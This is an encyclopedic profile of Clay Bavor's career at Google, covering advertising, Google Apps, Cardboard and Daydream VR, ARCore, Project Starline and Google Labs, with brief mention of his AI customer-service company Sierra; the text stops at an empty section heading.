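# Clay Bavor: his career at Google and Sierra

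## From Princeton to Google's advertising and office software

Clay Bavor is an American product executive who spent 18 years at Google and in 2023 co-founded Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for customer service. At Google he was a product manager and later managed other product managers. A product manager decides what a product should do and coordinates the engineers and designers who build it.

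Bavor joined Google from Princeton in 2005 and worked first on search, then on advertising. By December 2012 he was a director for Google Apps, the office software (Gmail, Docs, Drive and others) now sold as Google Workspace. In January 2016 Google put him in charge of virtual reality (VR), which replaces what the wearer sees with a computer-generated or recorded scene. He later also ran the company's work on augmented reality (AR), which adds digital images or information to the user's view of the real world, and Google Labs, a division for long-term projects formed in November 2021. He left in March 2023. Sierra's products use large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. An AI agent is software built on such a model that can answer questions and carry out tasks, such as processing a return.

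Bavor described the order of his early jobs in a 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*. Most of the dates and job titles come from Google's announcements and press coverage from the time.

### Early interests and Princeton

Bavor grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he watched the dotcom bubble grow and burst. He told Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Google's New Head of Virtual Reality on What They’re Planning Next*, that he had been obsessed since childhood with making unreal things look real, and that this drew him to photorealism, computer modelling and VR. Levy (2017), in *Inside Google’s Slow-Mo VR Moonshot*, traces his obsession with VR to his teens. Both journalists interviewed him while he was promoting Google's VR products, when a story of lifelong enthusiasm was useful publicity, but his work as a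 student also suggests that the interest predated his career.

A Princeton online gallery from 2005 includes a picture by Bavor and Jesse Levinson, and lists both as computer science students in the class of 2005. In *The Average Princetonian*, Bavor and Levinson (2005) explained that the picture consists of about two dozen templates, each an average version of a facial feature. Face-recognition algorithms use such templates to locate points on a face. They made the templates by combining photographs of 150 Princeton students, using software they had written for their senior thesis. Contrary Research reported in a 2026 profile of Sierra that Bavor has a bachelor's degree in computer science.

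He also built online services for other students. In March 2005 The Daily Princetonian (2005) reported that he had launched pBay, a free auction site where people at Princeton could buy, sell and swap belongings. The name referred to eBay, which Meg Whitman, a Princeton graduate, then ran. The site was part of Point, the student government's new web portal, which Bavor had also created. pBay was closer than his thesis to his later work because it was a working service that met a need of the people around him.

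Bavor went to Google straight after graduating. Fitzpatrick wrote in January 2016 that Bavor had recently passed his tenth anniversary there, which fits a start in 2005.

### The Associate Product Manager programme

Bavor joined Google through its Associate Product Manager programme, a scheme for hiring recent graduates as product managers. He was in the third class of recruits and recalls that Bret Taylor, later his business partner, was in the first. The two met in those early days.

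Business Insider traced what became of some of the programme's alumni. Jeff Bartelma worked on product search, and Si Shen worked on Android and then on Maps. Justin Rosenstein worked on communication tools, including the first prototype of Google's chat service. Jini Kim was one of the first product managers at Google Health, and Taylor led the creation of Google Maps. Google was giving people near the start of their careers a say over its products, some of them new. However, Business Insider's selection favours people who did well, and some of these jobs may have come after the programme.

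Google chose the programme's later leaders from among its graduates. Brian Rakowski, the first associate product manager, ran it after Marissa Mayer left. He added a series of talks in which former members, including those who had quit Google, spoke to current ones. Many had quit to start companies such as Asana, Optimizely and Quip, but Bavor stayed.

### Search and advertising

Bavor has given no date for his move from search to advertising, but an internal email shows that he was close to the advertising business by January 2009. In the email, *David Rosenblatt's Overview of Google's Display Strategy*, Bender (2009) sent colleagues Bavor's notes on a talk Rosenblatt gave to sales teams in London. Rosenblatt had joined Google from DoubleClick, an advertising technology company Google had bought. The email later became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case over Google's advertising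 technology.

The talk was about display advertising, the banners and other graphic ads on web pages. Rosenblatt began by describing how publishers sold their ad space. Their own sales staff sold the best of it directly, and the rest, known as remnant inventory, went to two or three ad networks, which resold it to advertisers. He thought publishers lost money this way for two reasons. Hundreds of networks existed, but only a handful competed for any one site's space, and publishers decided which pages counted as premium before they knew what anyone would pay. A stock-quotes page classed as remnant might be worth ten times as much to the right buyer.

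His remedy was to run all of a publisher's space through one piece of software, the ad server, and let every network bid for it in an exchange. Owning the server appealed to Google because it gave the company the first look at each ad slot. By Rosenblatt's rough figures, Google's systems served about 18 billion ads a day, and if Google could sell a tenth of those slots itself at a dollar per thousand, it would bring in $1.8 million a day, or about $657 million a year. Publishers would also find it very hard to leave, since changing ad servers was, he said, "a nightmare".

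All of these opinions are Rosenblatt's. Bavor typed them up, lightly edited them, added headings, and put explanations in brackets where colleagues might not follow. One bracketed note explains that publishers had kept remnant space off DoubleClick's server because the serving fees took too much of the little that networks paid for it. The notes show that Bavor knew the business well enough to explain it to others, but they are not evidence that he set the strategy. The email does not give his job title.

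Two years later Bavor was Product Management Director, Mobile Display Ads. He signed a post under that title marking the first anniversary of Google's purchase of AdMob, a network that places ads in mobile apps and on mobile sites (Google, 2011). He reported that traffic on the network had grown more than three and a half times in a year, to over 2.7 billion ad requests a day across more than 80,000 apps and sites. He also announced ad formats built for tablets and better tools for developers to advertise their own products inside their apps. A coming feature called mediation would let an app choose the best ad on offer from several competing networks, including Google's rivals. Rosenblatt's exchange had similarly made networks compete for each piece of ad space.

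It is hard to say how much Bavor contributed to AdMob's growth. Search Engine Land's *A Year Later* credited the acquisition with cementing Google's lead in mobile advertising, since Google's own mobile display efforts had previously been comparatively weak. Several of AdMob's managers were still there, including Mark Schaaf, who directed engineering for mobile display ads, and Jason Spero, who directed mobile sales. Bavor led the product side of a business that other people had founded, at a time when smartphone use was rising fast.

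### Google Apps

Sometime in the next year and a half he moved to Google's office software, where he has said he ran the product and design teams for several years. He announced two changes there, in 2012 and 2013, that affected a great many users. Both changed how Google packaged what it already had and added few features.

The first ended free Google Apps for new business customers. Google had offered a free version alongside the paid one, which dated from 2007 and cost $50 per user per year (Weiss, 2012, *Google Drops Free Google Apps for Business*). By late 2012, only firms with ten or fewer employees could still sign up for the free version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Dumps Freebie Apps For Small Businesses* (2012).

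On 6 December, Bavor (2012), then Director of Product Management for Google Apps, argued in *Changes to Google Apps for businesses* that the free version suited neither businesses nor individuals. Businesses soon outgrew it and wanted round-the-clock support and larger inboxes, and individuals often had to wait for new features while Google made them ready for business use. Individuals would now open an ordinary free Google account, and companies of every size would buy the paid version, which included 24-hour phone support, a 25 GB inbox and a 99.9% uptime guarantee, allowing a little under nine hours of downtime a year. The price stayed at $50. Existing customers kept the version they had, including the free one, and schools and universities still paid nothing.

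The change meant that a new firm of ten people would pay $500 a year for a service that had been free. Weiss largely repeated Google's reasoning. NetForLawyers, a website for lawyers, called the claim that businesses quickly outgrow the free version a "wild overstatement". Its own staff had used that version for more than five years before they needed telephone support, and then only to undo a problem that Google had caused. One small firm may not be typical, and this one did end up paying. But Bavor gave no figures for how many businesses upgraded or how soon, so his readers could not check his central claim. His argument about individuals is stronger because it follows from how the product worked. Anyone on a business service gets features only as fast as businesses can accept them.

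The second change concerned storage. Until May 2013, a personal account had 10 GB for Gmail and a separate 5 GB for Drive and for photos on Google+, the company's social network. Bavor (2013), in *Bringing it all together*, explained that this division made less sense now that people could insert a Drive file into an email or share a photo from Drive on Google+. He gave the example of someone who was close to the Drive limit but used only 2 GB in Gmail. Under the old rules, that person could not use the remaining 8 GB for Drive files. Google replaced the two allowances with a single 15 GB that users could divide as they liked, and a chart on the storage page showed how much each product used. Extra space started at $4.99 a month for 100 GB, and Gmail, previously capped at 25 GB even with an upgrade, could now use all of it.

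Bavor (2013) also signed the announcement for business customers, whose inboxes would no longer be capped at 25 GB if they bought more storage. Google again combined the Gmail and Drive allowances, but business customers had more space, with 25 GB for Gmail and 5 GB for Drive becoming a shared 30 GB (Google, 2013). Files made in Docs, Sheets and Slides still did not count towards the limit, and photos uploaded to Google+ counted only if they were larger than 2,048 pixels.

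Total free storage stayed at 15 GB. Only the limit for Drive and photos tripled, and only somebody with an empty inbox could reach it. Some of the press overstated the change. SiliconANGLE's *3 Reasons Why Google Tripled its Free Storage* (2013) reported that free storage had gone from 5 GB to 15 GB. Rodriguez (2013), in *Google combines cloud storage for Gmail, Drive, Google+ services*, gave the old and new allowances correctly. Bavor's post did not mention that, because Gmail no longer had 10 GB of its own, a large photo collection could now take up space a person needed for email.

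Bavor explained these decisions in posts under his name, and his job makes it likely that he had a large part in them, but neither post credits anyone with the idea. Not every announcement from his area appeared under his name. Sundar Pichai, then the senior vice president for Android, Chrome and Apps, announced Inbox in October 2014 in *An inbox that works for you* (Pichai, 2014). Inbox was a new kind of email program from the people behind Gmail.

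The sources are clearer about which teams Bavor led than about which decisions he made. Fitzpatrick says he ran the product and design teams for Gmail and Docs, and HumanX's *Clay Bavor*, a 2026 conference biography, adds Drive and the business edition of Google Apps. Neither mentions engineering. By 2015 his title was vice president of product management. Business Insider gives Rakowski the same rank, with Android as his area, so the title did not carry authority over every product manager at Google.

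### Leaving the office software

Bavor's first VR work was on Cardboard, a cheap viewer that turns a smartphone into a VR headset, which Google released in June 2014. Fitzpatrick reports that Bavor led the Cardboard team from close to its beginning while still running the Gmail and Docs teams. He did both jobs for about a year and a half. UploadVR's *Meet Google's New VP of Virtual Reality, Clay Bavor*, drawing on the technology site Re/code, said that he had been spending more and more of his time on VR and less on the apps.

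Bavor gave up Google Apps in January 2016. Vanian (2016) reported on 12 January, in *Google Takes Big Step In Its Virtual Reality Push*, that Google had created a VR division led by Bavor. A Google spokesman confirmed the appointment to Reuters. Reuters' *Google Creates Virtual Reality Division* cited Re/code as reporting that his old responsibilities went to Diane Greene, a senior vice president.

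Other accounts seem to date the change earlier because they use a different starting point. Levy wrote in May 2017 that Bavor had spent three years in VR, which includes the part-time period from 2014. Bavor told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that he had spent "the last, really 10 years" at Google on forward-looking projects. That count is generous, since he left in March 2023, a little over seven years after the appointment and not quite nine after Cardboard came out.

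## Virtual and augmented reality at Google: Cardboard and Daydream

Cardboard, the viewer that drew Bavor into full-time VR work, relied on the user's phone for its screen, sensors and computing power. According to Fitzpatrick, the rest was about half a pizza box's worth of cardboard, two lenses, two magnets, some Velcro and a rubber band.

The user puts the phone into the front of the box and looks at it through the lenses. Linowes and Schoen's *Cardboard VR Projects for Android* explains that the screen shows two slightly offset views of the same scene side by side. Each eye sees only its own half of the screen, and the brain combines the two views into a scene with depth. The lenses let the eyes focus on a screen that would otherwise be too close. They also distort the picture, so the software first distorts it the opposite way. When the user turns their head, the phone's motion sensors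 detect the movement and the software redraws the scene to match.

Users could not tap the touchscreen while the phone was inside the viewer, so the team used a magnet as a button. Moving the magnet changed the magnetic field around the phone. The phone's magnetometer, which normally serves as a compass, detected the change, and the software treated it as a click. This was ingenious but limiting, because users could do little more than click. The sensors also tracked only the head's rotation, so leaning towards an object did not make it appear closer.

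### From a side project to 15 million viewers

David Coz and Damien Henry invented Cardboard at the Google Cultural Institute in Paris. Road to VR (2014) reported that it began as a "20% time" project, under a Google policy that let employees spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas. Henry writes in *Google Cardboard* that the first versions were made at home in October 2013 and the first series in March 2014.

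Bavor became involved that spring. He told Fitzpatrick that colleagues knew him as "the VR nerd", so when Coz arrived in California with a prototype, someone soon said that Bavor had to see it. Eight and a half weeks before Google's 2014 developer conference, Sundar Pichai gave Bavor the job of turning the Cardboard prototype into a product to launch there. The plan was to put a viewer in each visitor's gift bag. The night before the conference, Pichai decided to announce Cardboard on stage instead, though by Bavor's account Pichai had not seen the finished version. Engadget's *Pichai unveiled Cardboard before seeing the final design* (2016) retells the story from a BuzzFeed profile.

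He then had to persuade the rest of Google. According to Rao (2016), in *Inside Daydream, Google's New VR Ecosystem*, he fitted out a conference room with high-end VR equipment from the games company Valve and invited employees to try it. In January 2016, Google put him in charge of a VR division that grew out of this work.

Google said that people had more than half a million Cardboard viewers by late 2014. Bavor (2016), in *(Un)folding a virtual journey with Google Cardboard*, reported 5 million in January 2016. Amit Singh, who ran the business side of Google's VR and AR work, reported more than 10 million in February 2017 (Singh, 2017, *More ways to watch and play with AR and VR*). Google's total was 15 million in November 2019, according to The Next Web's *Google open sources Cardboard VR after killing its Daydream project* (2019).

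These figures count viewers shipped, and many people got one without asking for it. Fortune (2017) noted that Google had given away millions, and that The New York Times had sent a million to its subscribers in 2015. UploadVR cautioned that the shipments did not show how many people had used a viewer even once. App downloads, a better sign of interest, rose from 25 million in January 2016 to 160 million thirteen months later, or from about five per viewer to sixteen. But one enthusiast can download many apps, and a download does not show that anyone opened the app more than once.

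### Bavor's case for VR

Most uses of VR in 2016 were games, and Google was not a games company. Asked why Google was investing in VR, Bavor replied that the company had always dealt in information, and that experience is often the richest form of it. He said that reading about the streets of Paris is very different from walking down them, and that VR could come closer to the experience of being there. He therefore saw VR as part of Google's mission to organise the world's information and make it accessible. In the same interview, Popular Science's *Google VR And The Quest For Wireless, Affordable Virtual Reality*, he predicted many uses, from courtside seats at a game to a giant virtual monitor for working on a plane. He told Rao that a theatre could sell the same Broadway seat 10 million times.

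This explains why Google would want VR to succeed, but it is less useful for predicting how often people would put on a headset. Someone who would love to see Machu Picchu in VR may only want to do it once.

In a May 2017 essay, *Virtual and augmented realities*, Bavor argued that computers became useful to more people whenever a layer of abstraction between people and computers was removed. The first users had to rewire the machine. Later ones used punch cards, then typed commands, then windows and icons, then touchscreens and speech. Some abstraction remains. A phone map shows a blue dot, and its owner has to work out which way to walk, whereas an AR device could show the way to a restaurant table. Bavor regarded VR and AR as points on one spectrum, which he called immersive computing, and thought it was the "inevitable next step".

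The history only partly supports him. Touchscreens and speech made computers more convenient as well as more natural. A headset is more natural only once the user has fetched it, put it on and, with VR, shut out the room. Bavor knew this and put friction first on his list of things that had to improve.

### Daydream

Bavor announced Daydream, Google's second VR system, in May 2016. Cardboard used phones that had not been designed for VR. For Daydream, Google set standards for the phone, headset and controller together, and adapted Android to suit them. Rao reports that developing the headset and controller took a year and a half and about 100 prototypes, compared with a few weeks for Cardboard. Other manufacturers could build their own Daydream phones and headsets, as they did with Android, and Google hoped to earn money by selling apps and other content.

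The standards for phones covered screen resolution and latency, the delay between a head movement and the matching change in the image. If the image lags, what the wearer sees doesn't match the motion sensed by the inner ear, and the wearer can feel sick, as Levy recalls happening with 1990s headsets. The sensors, processor and screen all add to the delay. Bavor told display engineers in 2017 that an ordinary liquid crystal display could take up to 20 milliseconds to change, which was too slow when added to the other delays. Google and Sharp had cut that to under 6 milliseconds, according to Display Daily's *KN2 Google Makes AR/VR Display Breakthroughs*.

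Daydream replaced Cardboard's single button with a hand controller, a small wand with sensors that measured which way it was pointing. Users could aim at one thing while looking at another. In the shooting game Gunjack 2, for example, a player could kill one alien while watching the next approach. The controller measured only rotation, and its forward direction could drift out of line with the headset's. The podcaster Kent Bye noticed this when he moved between programs, and Bavor agreed that users would sometimes have to recentre it (Bye, 2016, *Google's Clay Bavor on Daydream View, YouTube, & AI in VR*). Every Daydream user would have the same controller, so developers knew what to design for.

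Google's own headset, Daydream View, went on sale in November 2016 for $79. It was made of soft fabric and, unlike the original Cardboard, had a strap. Bye was disappointed that it let in light and fitted him badly, and he preferred Samsung's rival Gear VR. He thought the second version, a year later, was far better and about as good as the Gear VR. Bavor said in Voices of VR's *Google's Clay Bavor on Ambient Computing, Conversational Interfaces, & AR & VR* that new lenses widened the field of view by 10 to 15 degrees, and that a new face pad spread the weight and kept out more light. He said a magnesium plate in the front panel also drew heat away from the phone, because a phone slows its processor when it gets too hot, which could cut short a long session.

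Video was the most popular entertainment on Daydream, and YouTube was its top app. To store a video that surrounds the viewer, software has to flatten a sphere onto a rectangle, and the obvious method wastes detail on the top and bottom, where people seldom look. Google developed a method that spreads the detail more evenly. Daydream use was still light, averaging about 40 minutes a week, or less than six minutes a day, though Singh presented the average as a sign of progress.

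In May 2017, Bavor (2017) announced standalone headsets in *The latest on VR and AR at Google I/O*. They would have a built-in screen and processor, so they would not need a phone. HTC and Lenovo would make them from a design that Google had developed with the chipmaker Qualcomm. Google's positional tracking system, WorldSense, would measure where a headset moved in space as well as which way it turned, so a wearer could lean in or step to one side. It needed no sensors around the room. Levy tried a prototype and found it much smoother than Daydream View or the Gear VR. He also saw Seurat, a Google technique for simplifying graphics, which cut a Star Wars scene from 50 million triangles to about 70,000 so that a mobile processor could draw it.

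Price and the controller remained weaknesses. Brian Blau, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubted that many people would pay more than $500 for such a headset. He told WNYC for *In Google's Vision Of The Future, Computing Is Immersive* that enthusiasts would want something more powerful and casual users might not want to spend much. Blau had been optimistic about Daydream a year earlier, when it meant a cheap accessory for a phone. In May 2018, Road to VR reported that Google had advised against expecting positionally tracked controllers for Lenovo's headset, the Mirage Solo. Wearers could walk up to a virtual object but could not reach for it naturally.

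### How many pixels VR would need

Headset images also lacked sharpness, which better tracking could not fix. Bavor explained the scale of that problem in a May 2017 keynote at Display Week, a display-industry conference. Display Daily reported that headsets then gave people the equivalent of 20/100 vision, which means having to stand 20 feet from something that people with normal sight can make out at 100 feet. The best headsets had a 110-degree field of view, compared with about 200 degrees for human sight, and their displays had around two megapixels.

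These numbers are roughly consistent. Normal eyesight can distinguish about 60 pixels per degree, so 20/100 vision, which is five times coarser, can distinguish about 12. At that resolution, a 110-degree field of view is 1,320 pixels wide. A square image of that width has about 1.7 million pixels, close to Bavor's two megapixels.

*Advances in Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality Technologies* puts the field of view of one eye at about 160 by 175 degrees. At 60 pixels per degree, that is 9,600 by 10,500 pixels, or roughly 100 million per eye, some 50 times as many as headsets had. Bavor's essay put the gap at about 30 times, which would give 60 million pixels, enough for the smaller area that both eyes see at once.

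He told the audience that Google and a major manufacturer were developing a display with 20 megapixels per eye. Over a 110-degree field of view, that would give about 40 pixels per degree, or roughly 20/30 vision. At 24 bits per pixel, the display for one eye would need 43 gigabits of data a second if redrawn 90 times a second, or 58 if redrawn 120 times. Two eyes would need 86 to 115 gigabits a second. Bavor's own estimate was 50 to 100, according to Brennan (2017), in *Google is Developing a VR Display With 10x More Pixels*.

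His answer was foveated rendering. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so a camera in the headset can track the eyes while the computer draws only that spot sharply. This greatly reduces the rendering work, but the tracking has to be accurate and fast, or the wearer will notice the blurred part.

Google and LG built such a display. Tom's Hardware's *LG, Google Designed An 18-Megapixel, 120Hz Display For VR Headsets* describes a panel of 4,800 by 3,840 pixels, when the best headsets on sale had 2.3 million pixels per eye. It was a prototype, and Daydream users never got anything like it. In October 2017 Bavor told Voices of VR that comfortable work with text would need something like 20/40 vision and was a couple of years away.

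### From Tango to ARCore

In the Popular Science interview, Bavor had said his team was focused on VR. By May 2017 he was also in charge of AR, including Tango, a technology that let a phone track its own movement and sense the space around it. Tango phones had a depth sensor, which measures the distance to nearby surfaces, so an app could place a virtual object on a real floor and keep it there as the user walked round it. WorldSense used the same technology, as did Google's Visual Positioning Service, which located phones indoors. In some branches of Lowe's, an American hardware chain, the service could guide people to the shelf holding a particular bolt.

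Few people could use Tango because it required a special sensor. When Levy wrote about it, only one phone had the sensor, and a second was due that summer.

ARCore, which Google announced in August 2017, does not need the depth sensor. It tracks distinctive points in the ordinary camera's image and combines their movement with motion-sensor readings to work out how the phone has moved. It can also find flat surfaces such as tables. The method requires knowing exactly how each lens bends light, and lenses vary, so Google calibrated the camera of every Pixel 2 phone individually. Bavor said that ARCore would run on more than 100 million phones at launch. Google retired the Tango brand.

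Apple had announced a similar system, ARKit, that June, and Bye suggested to Bavor that ARCore was a reaction to it. Bavor answered that Google had been working on ARCore for a while and announced it when it was ready. Google could hardly have developed ARCore in the twelve weeks after Apple's announcement, so his claim that work had begun earlier is believable. Apple may still have influenced the timing of Google's announcement and the decision to stop waiting for phones with depth sensors.

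Google Lens, introduced in May 2017, used the camera more simply. A user could point a phone at a flower to learn its name, or at a book to see reviews. Lens was more like a search engine than a virtual world, but Bavor saw it as part of the same effort to fit computing into people's surroundings. He had modest hopes for AR stickers, cartoon characters that Pixel owners could add to a camera scene. He said they would introduce people to AR, much as Cardboard had introduced them to VR.

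### The end of Daydream

On 15 October 2019 Google stopped selling Daydream View and launched the Pixel 4, a phone that did not support Daydream. In a statement reproduced in Wareable's *Pour one out*, Google cited "clear limitations constraining smartphone VR from being a viable long-term solution". The main one was the "immense friction" caused by people having to put their phone in a headset and lose access to their apps. Fewer consumers and developers had adopted Daydream than Google had hoped, and use of the headset was falling. Existing owners could keep using the app and store.

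There had been earlier signs of the decision. Google had released the cheaper Pixel 3a without Daydream support earlier that year, and several VR researchers had left the company, according to UploadVR's *Google's Daydream Over?*. Google had also closed Spotlight Stories, its VR film studio.

John Carmack, the chief technology officer of Oculus, had just given much the same explanation for the decline of the Gear VR. If people have to take their phone out of its case and dock it in a headset, he said, "you will use it twice" (Nepori, 2019, *Google is open-sourcing Cardboard, its cheap smartphone-based VR headset*). Oculus had developed the Gear VR with Samsung, so Carmack was criticising his own company's product, which makes his explanation more credible. GamesBeat's *Google discontinues Daydream VR* (2019) put more weight on quality and argued that the industry was moving to more powerful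 headsets. Bavor had considered that route, telling Levy that Google had $2,000 headsets in its laboratory but saw no sense in trying to sell them.

Google blamed the failure of its VR products on their reliance on phones, which had also made them cheap. That does not explain why the company also gave up on Daydream's standalone headsets, which needed no phone. Their price and limited controllers may have contributed, but Google did not mention either in its statement.

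Bavor had asked for patience well before this. In his essay, he compared the VR of 2017 to the first commercial mobile phone, from 1984, and predicted that the technology would eventually succeed. He did not expect it to take 30 years, but because he set no date, Daydream's failure after three years does not refute that prediction. It is stronger evidence against his belief that phones would bring good VR to everyone in the meantime. He had also forecast that Daydream phones would sell in the tens of millions by the end of 2018. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence of demand for VR, because they included Samsung's Galaxy S8, which most people bought simply as a phone.

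Cardboard outlasted Daydream. Google published Cardboard's code in November 2019 so that other developers could maintain it. The company said that overall use had declined but remained steady for YouTube and virtual school trips. Google stopped selling the viewers in March 2021, as Hackaday's *Google calls it quits with VR but Cardboard lives on* (2021) reported. It had dropped the Daydream headset, which was meant to improve on them, 17 months earlier.

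## Project Starline and Google Labs

In May 2021, two months after it stopped selling Cardboard, Google publicly introduced Project Starline, a video booth for calls between two people. Each caller sits on a bench facing a large screen and sees the other life-size and in three dimensions, without a headset or glasses. This is a form of telepresence, technology that makes a distant person seem to be in the same room.

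Bavor wrote Google's announcement, *Project Starline*, according to TechRadar's *Google unveils its vision of the future of video calling*. He wrote that existing tools such as email and video calls fell far short of talking face to face. The project's video-calling booths relied on specialised hardware, and only a few Google offices had them. He wanted to make them cheaper and to put some of the technology into Google's ordinary communication products.

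Goode (2021) reported in *Google's Project Starline Videoconference Tech Wants to Turn You Into a Hologram* that work on Starline had begun more than five years earlier. The project was therefore not a response to the pandemic or to the end of Daydream, though Google's experience with headsets did affect Bavor's thinking. He told Goode that VR could take people to other places but had not brought them the people they cared about. He had also learned that it was nice to sit down and "not put anything on".

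Bavor was the executive in charge of Project Starline, and Andrew Nartker was the lead product manager. Sierra writes in its company biography that Bavor "started and led" the project. The 17 authors listed on its technical paper do not include Bavor, but they thanked him and Nartker for guidance and support. He probably contributed more to starting and directing the project than to its technical methods.

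### How the booth worked

People on ordinary video calls rarely make eye contact because the camera is not where the other person's eyes appear on the screen. Lawrence, Goldman and colleagues explain in *Project Starline* (2021) that a camera placed there would block the middle of the screen, and that the right position would change as people moved their heads. Starline films each person from around the edges of the screen, works out their shape, and calculates how they would look from the other person's position.

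Three groups of cameras film the person, two from above the screen and one from a low wall below it. Each group has a colour camera and two infrared cameras. Projectors cover the person with invisible infrared dots. The two infrared cameras in each group record each dot from slightly different positions, and the closer the dot is, the more its position differs between their images. Software uses this difference to calculate a depth map, an image in which each pixel records a distance. It does this 60 times a second. A fourth colour camera zooms in on the face, and four more cameras track the eyes, ears and mouth.

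This gives four streams of colour video and three of depth. Starline sends them separately instead of first combining them into a 3D model, because the team could not compress a moving model of that quality fast enough. It stores distance as brightness, so that graphics cards can compress the depth maps like any other video. Sending the streams took 28 megabits a second for a person sitting still in a plain shirt, and 102 for somebody moving their arms in a finely patterned one.

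The receiving computer then draws one picture for each of the viewer's eyes. For every pixel, it follows an imaginary line from the eye to find where the line meets the other person's body. At each point, the depth maps give up to three estimates of the distance to the surface, positive if the point is in front of it and negative if it is behind. The computer limits each estimate to 2 centimetres either way and averages them, giving noisy readings less weight. It then moves along the line by 0.8 times that average. When the average turns negative, the line has crossed the surface. The computer colours the pixel by blending the colour images, favouring the cameras that face that part of the body most directly.

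The usual method first builds a 3D grid, which took 10 milliseconds per frame. The new method took 1.5 milliseconds. At 60 frames a second, the computer has less than 17 milliseconds to do all the work for each frame.

The screen is a 65-inch panel behind a sheet of small lenses, which direct light from different pixels to each eye. When the viewer moves, the software changes which pixels show each eye's picture. The eye tracking lags by about 33 milliseconds, so the software predicts where the eyes will be. If the lag were too long, each eye could receive the other's picture, which is very uncomfortable. At the normal distance of 1.25 metres, the viewer sees about 45 pixels per degree without wearing a headset. Most VR headsets of the time showed fewer than 20, and in 2017 Bavor had hoped for about 40 in a headset.

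The system also makes a person's voice seem to come from their mouth on the screen. Four microphones pick up the voice, software uses the tracked position of the mouth to filter out other noise, and two loudspeakers play the sound at the other end. Each ear hears both loudspeakers, so for low-pitched sounds the system adds a signal that cancels what reaches the wrong ear. Above 1,500 hertz, small tracking errors would make this cancellation noisy, so the system adjusts the balance between the loudspeakers instead. In a test, 24 listeners took the simulated sound for a real loudspeaker about 66% of the time and correctly identified a real one about 74% of the time.

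The picture was less convincing than the sound. The image went flat when Goode moved a few inches to one side, and she noticed stray fragments on the screen. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that glasses, frizzy hair and fast hand movements caused visible errors.

### Was it better than a video call?

Bavor estimated that he had spent 50 hours in the booth. He told Goode that he would wake up the day after a call remembering that he had seen a colleague, not that they had talked by video. Google also tested the booth more formally.

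In the first study, 117 people used Starline for their real work meetings over nine months. They held 308 meetings and returned 296 surveys. They rated Starline better than their usual video calls in 98% of the answers on presence (the sense of being there with the other person) and 87% of those on personal connection. However, they were comparing Starline with their memory of other calls, and those who liked it could use it and answer the survey more often.

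The second study was a controlled experiment with 25 Google employees who did not work on the project. Each had a five-minute conversation with a researcher in Starline and another over ordinary video, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated presence at 4.52 in Starline and 2.88 on video. They also made 43% more hand gestures and 26% more nods in Starline, which is useful evidence because people are seldom aware of how often they nod. When they later wrote down what they remembered about the other person, they wrote 28% more words after using Starline.

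The memory result is weaker than it looks. If Starline made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 5.3% of the time, just over the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The researchers also counted words rather than correct facts. HP, which now sells the system, advertises the result as "a 28% increase in memory recall".

The comparison was fair in some ways, since both systems had a similar screen and seat, and the ordinary camera was at eye level, a better position than most people have. But its picture was only 720p, which is coarse for a screen that size, so a sharper flat picture might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also could not separate the effects of depth, eye contact and sound.

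Blascovich and Gomez (2023), in *How Project Starline improves remote communication*, described further Google experiments with about 20 to 30 people each. Participants reported 31% less fatigue after a 30-minute mock meeting in Starline than after one on video, a result Blascovich and Gomez called preliminary. In another experiment, participants looked at the other person's face 14% more in Starline than on video, and about as much as they did in person.

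A company can learn from studying its own staff this way. Random order makes it unlikely that the differences came from who took part or which system they tried first. But everyone knew which system they were using, and Google employees may be unusually keen on a new Google device. Five minutes is too short for the novelty to wear off. The experiments are good evidence that Starline feels better than a video call at first, but they provide little evidence about whether it improves a company's work enough to justify the cost.

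### From Starline to Google Beam

*Project Starline expands testing through an early access program* (Nartker, 2022) announced wider trials in October 2022. Bavor left Google five months later, so others turned Starline into a product. Google announced a partnership with HP in *Bringing Project Starline out of the lab*, and renamed the technology Google Beam in May 2025.

HP's version, HP Dimension, costs $24,999, and the Beam licence is extra, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Two people would therefore need about $50,000 of hardware to see each other in 3D. HP Dimension has the same size of screen as the prototype but seven cameras, as Android Authority reported, down from 14. At launch, 3D worked only for calls between two people. Google has since tried it with groups, but UC Today's *Google Beam Adds 3D Group Meeting Support for Zoom and Google Meet* described that as an experiment with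 no release date.

On 23 September 2026 Google announced that Beam was expanding to the US, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Japan, with 18 companies helping to sell it. Fifteen months earlier, HP had named the same six countries as its first markets. Customers include Netflix, Capital Group and the consultancy Bain, which tried Beam for interviewing job candidates, according to *Google Beam Expands to Six Countries With 18 Partners* (2026). Google also reported an eight-week study in which its teams felt 50% more connected and had 21% less need for follow-up meetings. Eight weeks is a better test than five minutes of whether the benefits come from novelty, but the participants were again Google's own staff.

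Li (2026) noted in *Google Beam 3D meeting booths coming to co-working spaces* that until then only large companies could get Beam. From October, people could book it at some of the shared offices that Industrious rents out in the US. Later that month, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google Beam is being deployed at 20 USO locations* that it was also going to centres run by the USO, a charity for American service members and their families. In his 2021 announcement, Bavor had mentioned friends and families as well as coworkers. The USO centres are a step towards that wider use, but at this price few families will have Beam at home.

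### The Labs reorganisation

In November 2021, six months after the Starline announcement, Google put Bavor in charge of a new group that brought together its AR and VR work, Starline, Area 120 and other long-term projects. Area 120 was an incubator where employees could develop their own product ideas full-time. Bavor reported directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. SiliconANGLE's *Google revives ‘Google Labs’, but not as we know it* (2021) credited TechCrunch with breaking the story.

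Road to VR's *Google's New 'Labs' Team Brings AR/VR, Project Starline & Area 120* quoted an internal memo that TechCrunch had obtained. A team called Labs was at the centre of the group, with the job of "extrapolating technology trends" and developing long-term projects. In MediaPost's *Google Labs Returns With Futuristic AR, VR Focus*, Google's spokesperson described the work more conservatively, saying that Bavor's projects would directly support the company's core products and businesses. Google had used the name Google Labs for a public test site between 2002 and 2011, but had no plans to make the new Labs a public brand.

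The change also had an administrative reason. Area 120 had been three layers below Pichai, although he had to approve every project that left it. Charles King, an analyst at Pund-IT, thought Google wanted someone to judge which projects deserved money and to relieve Pichai of routine decisions. He also saw the appointment as a sign of confidence in Bavor.

### The cuts at Area 120

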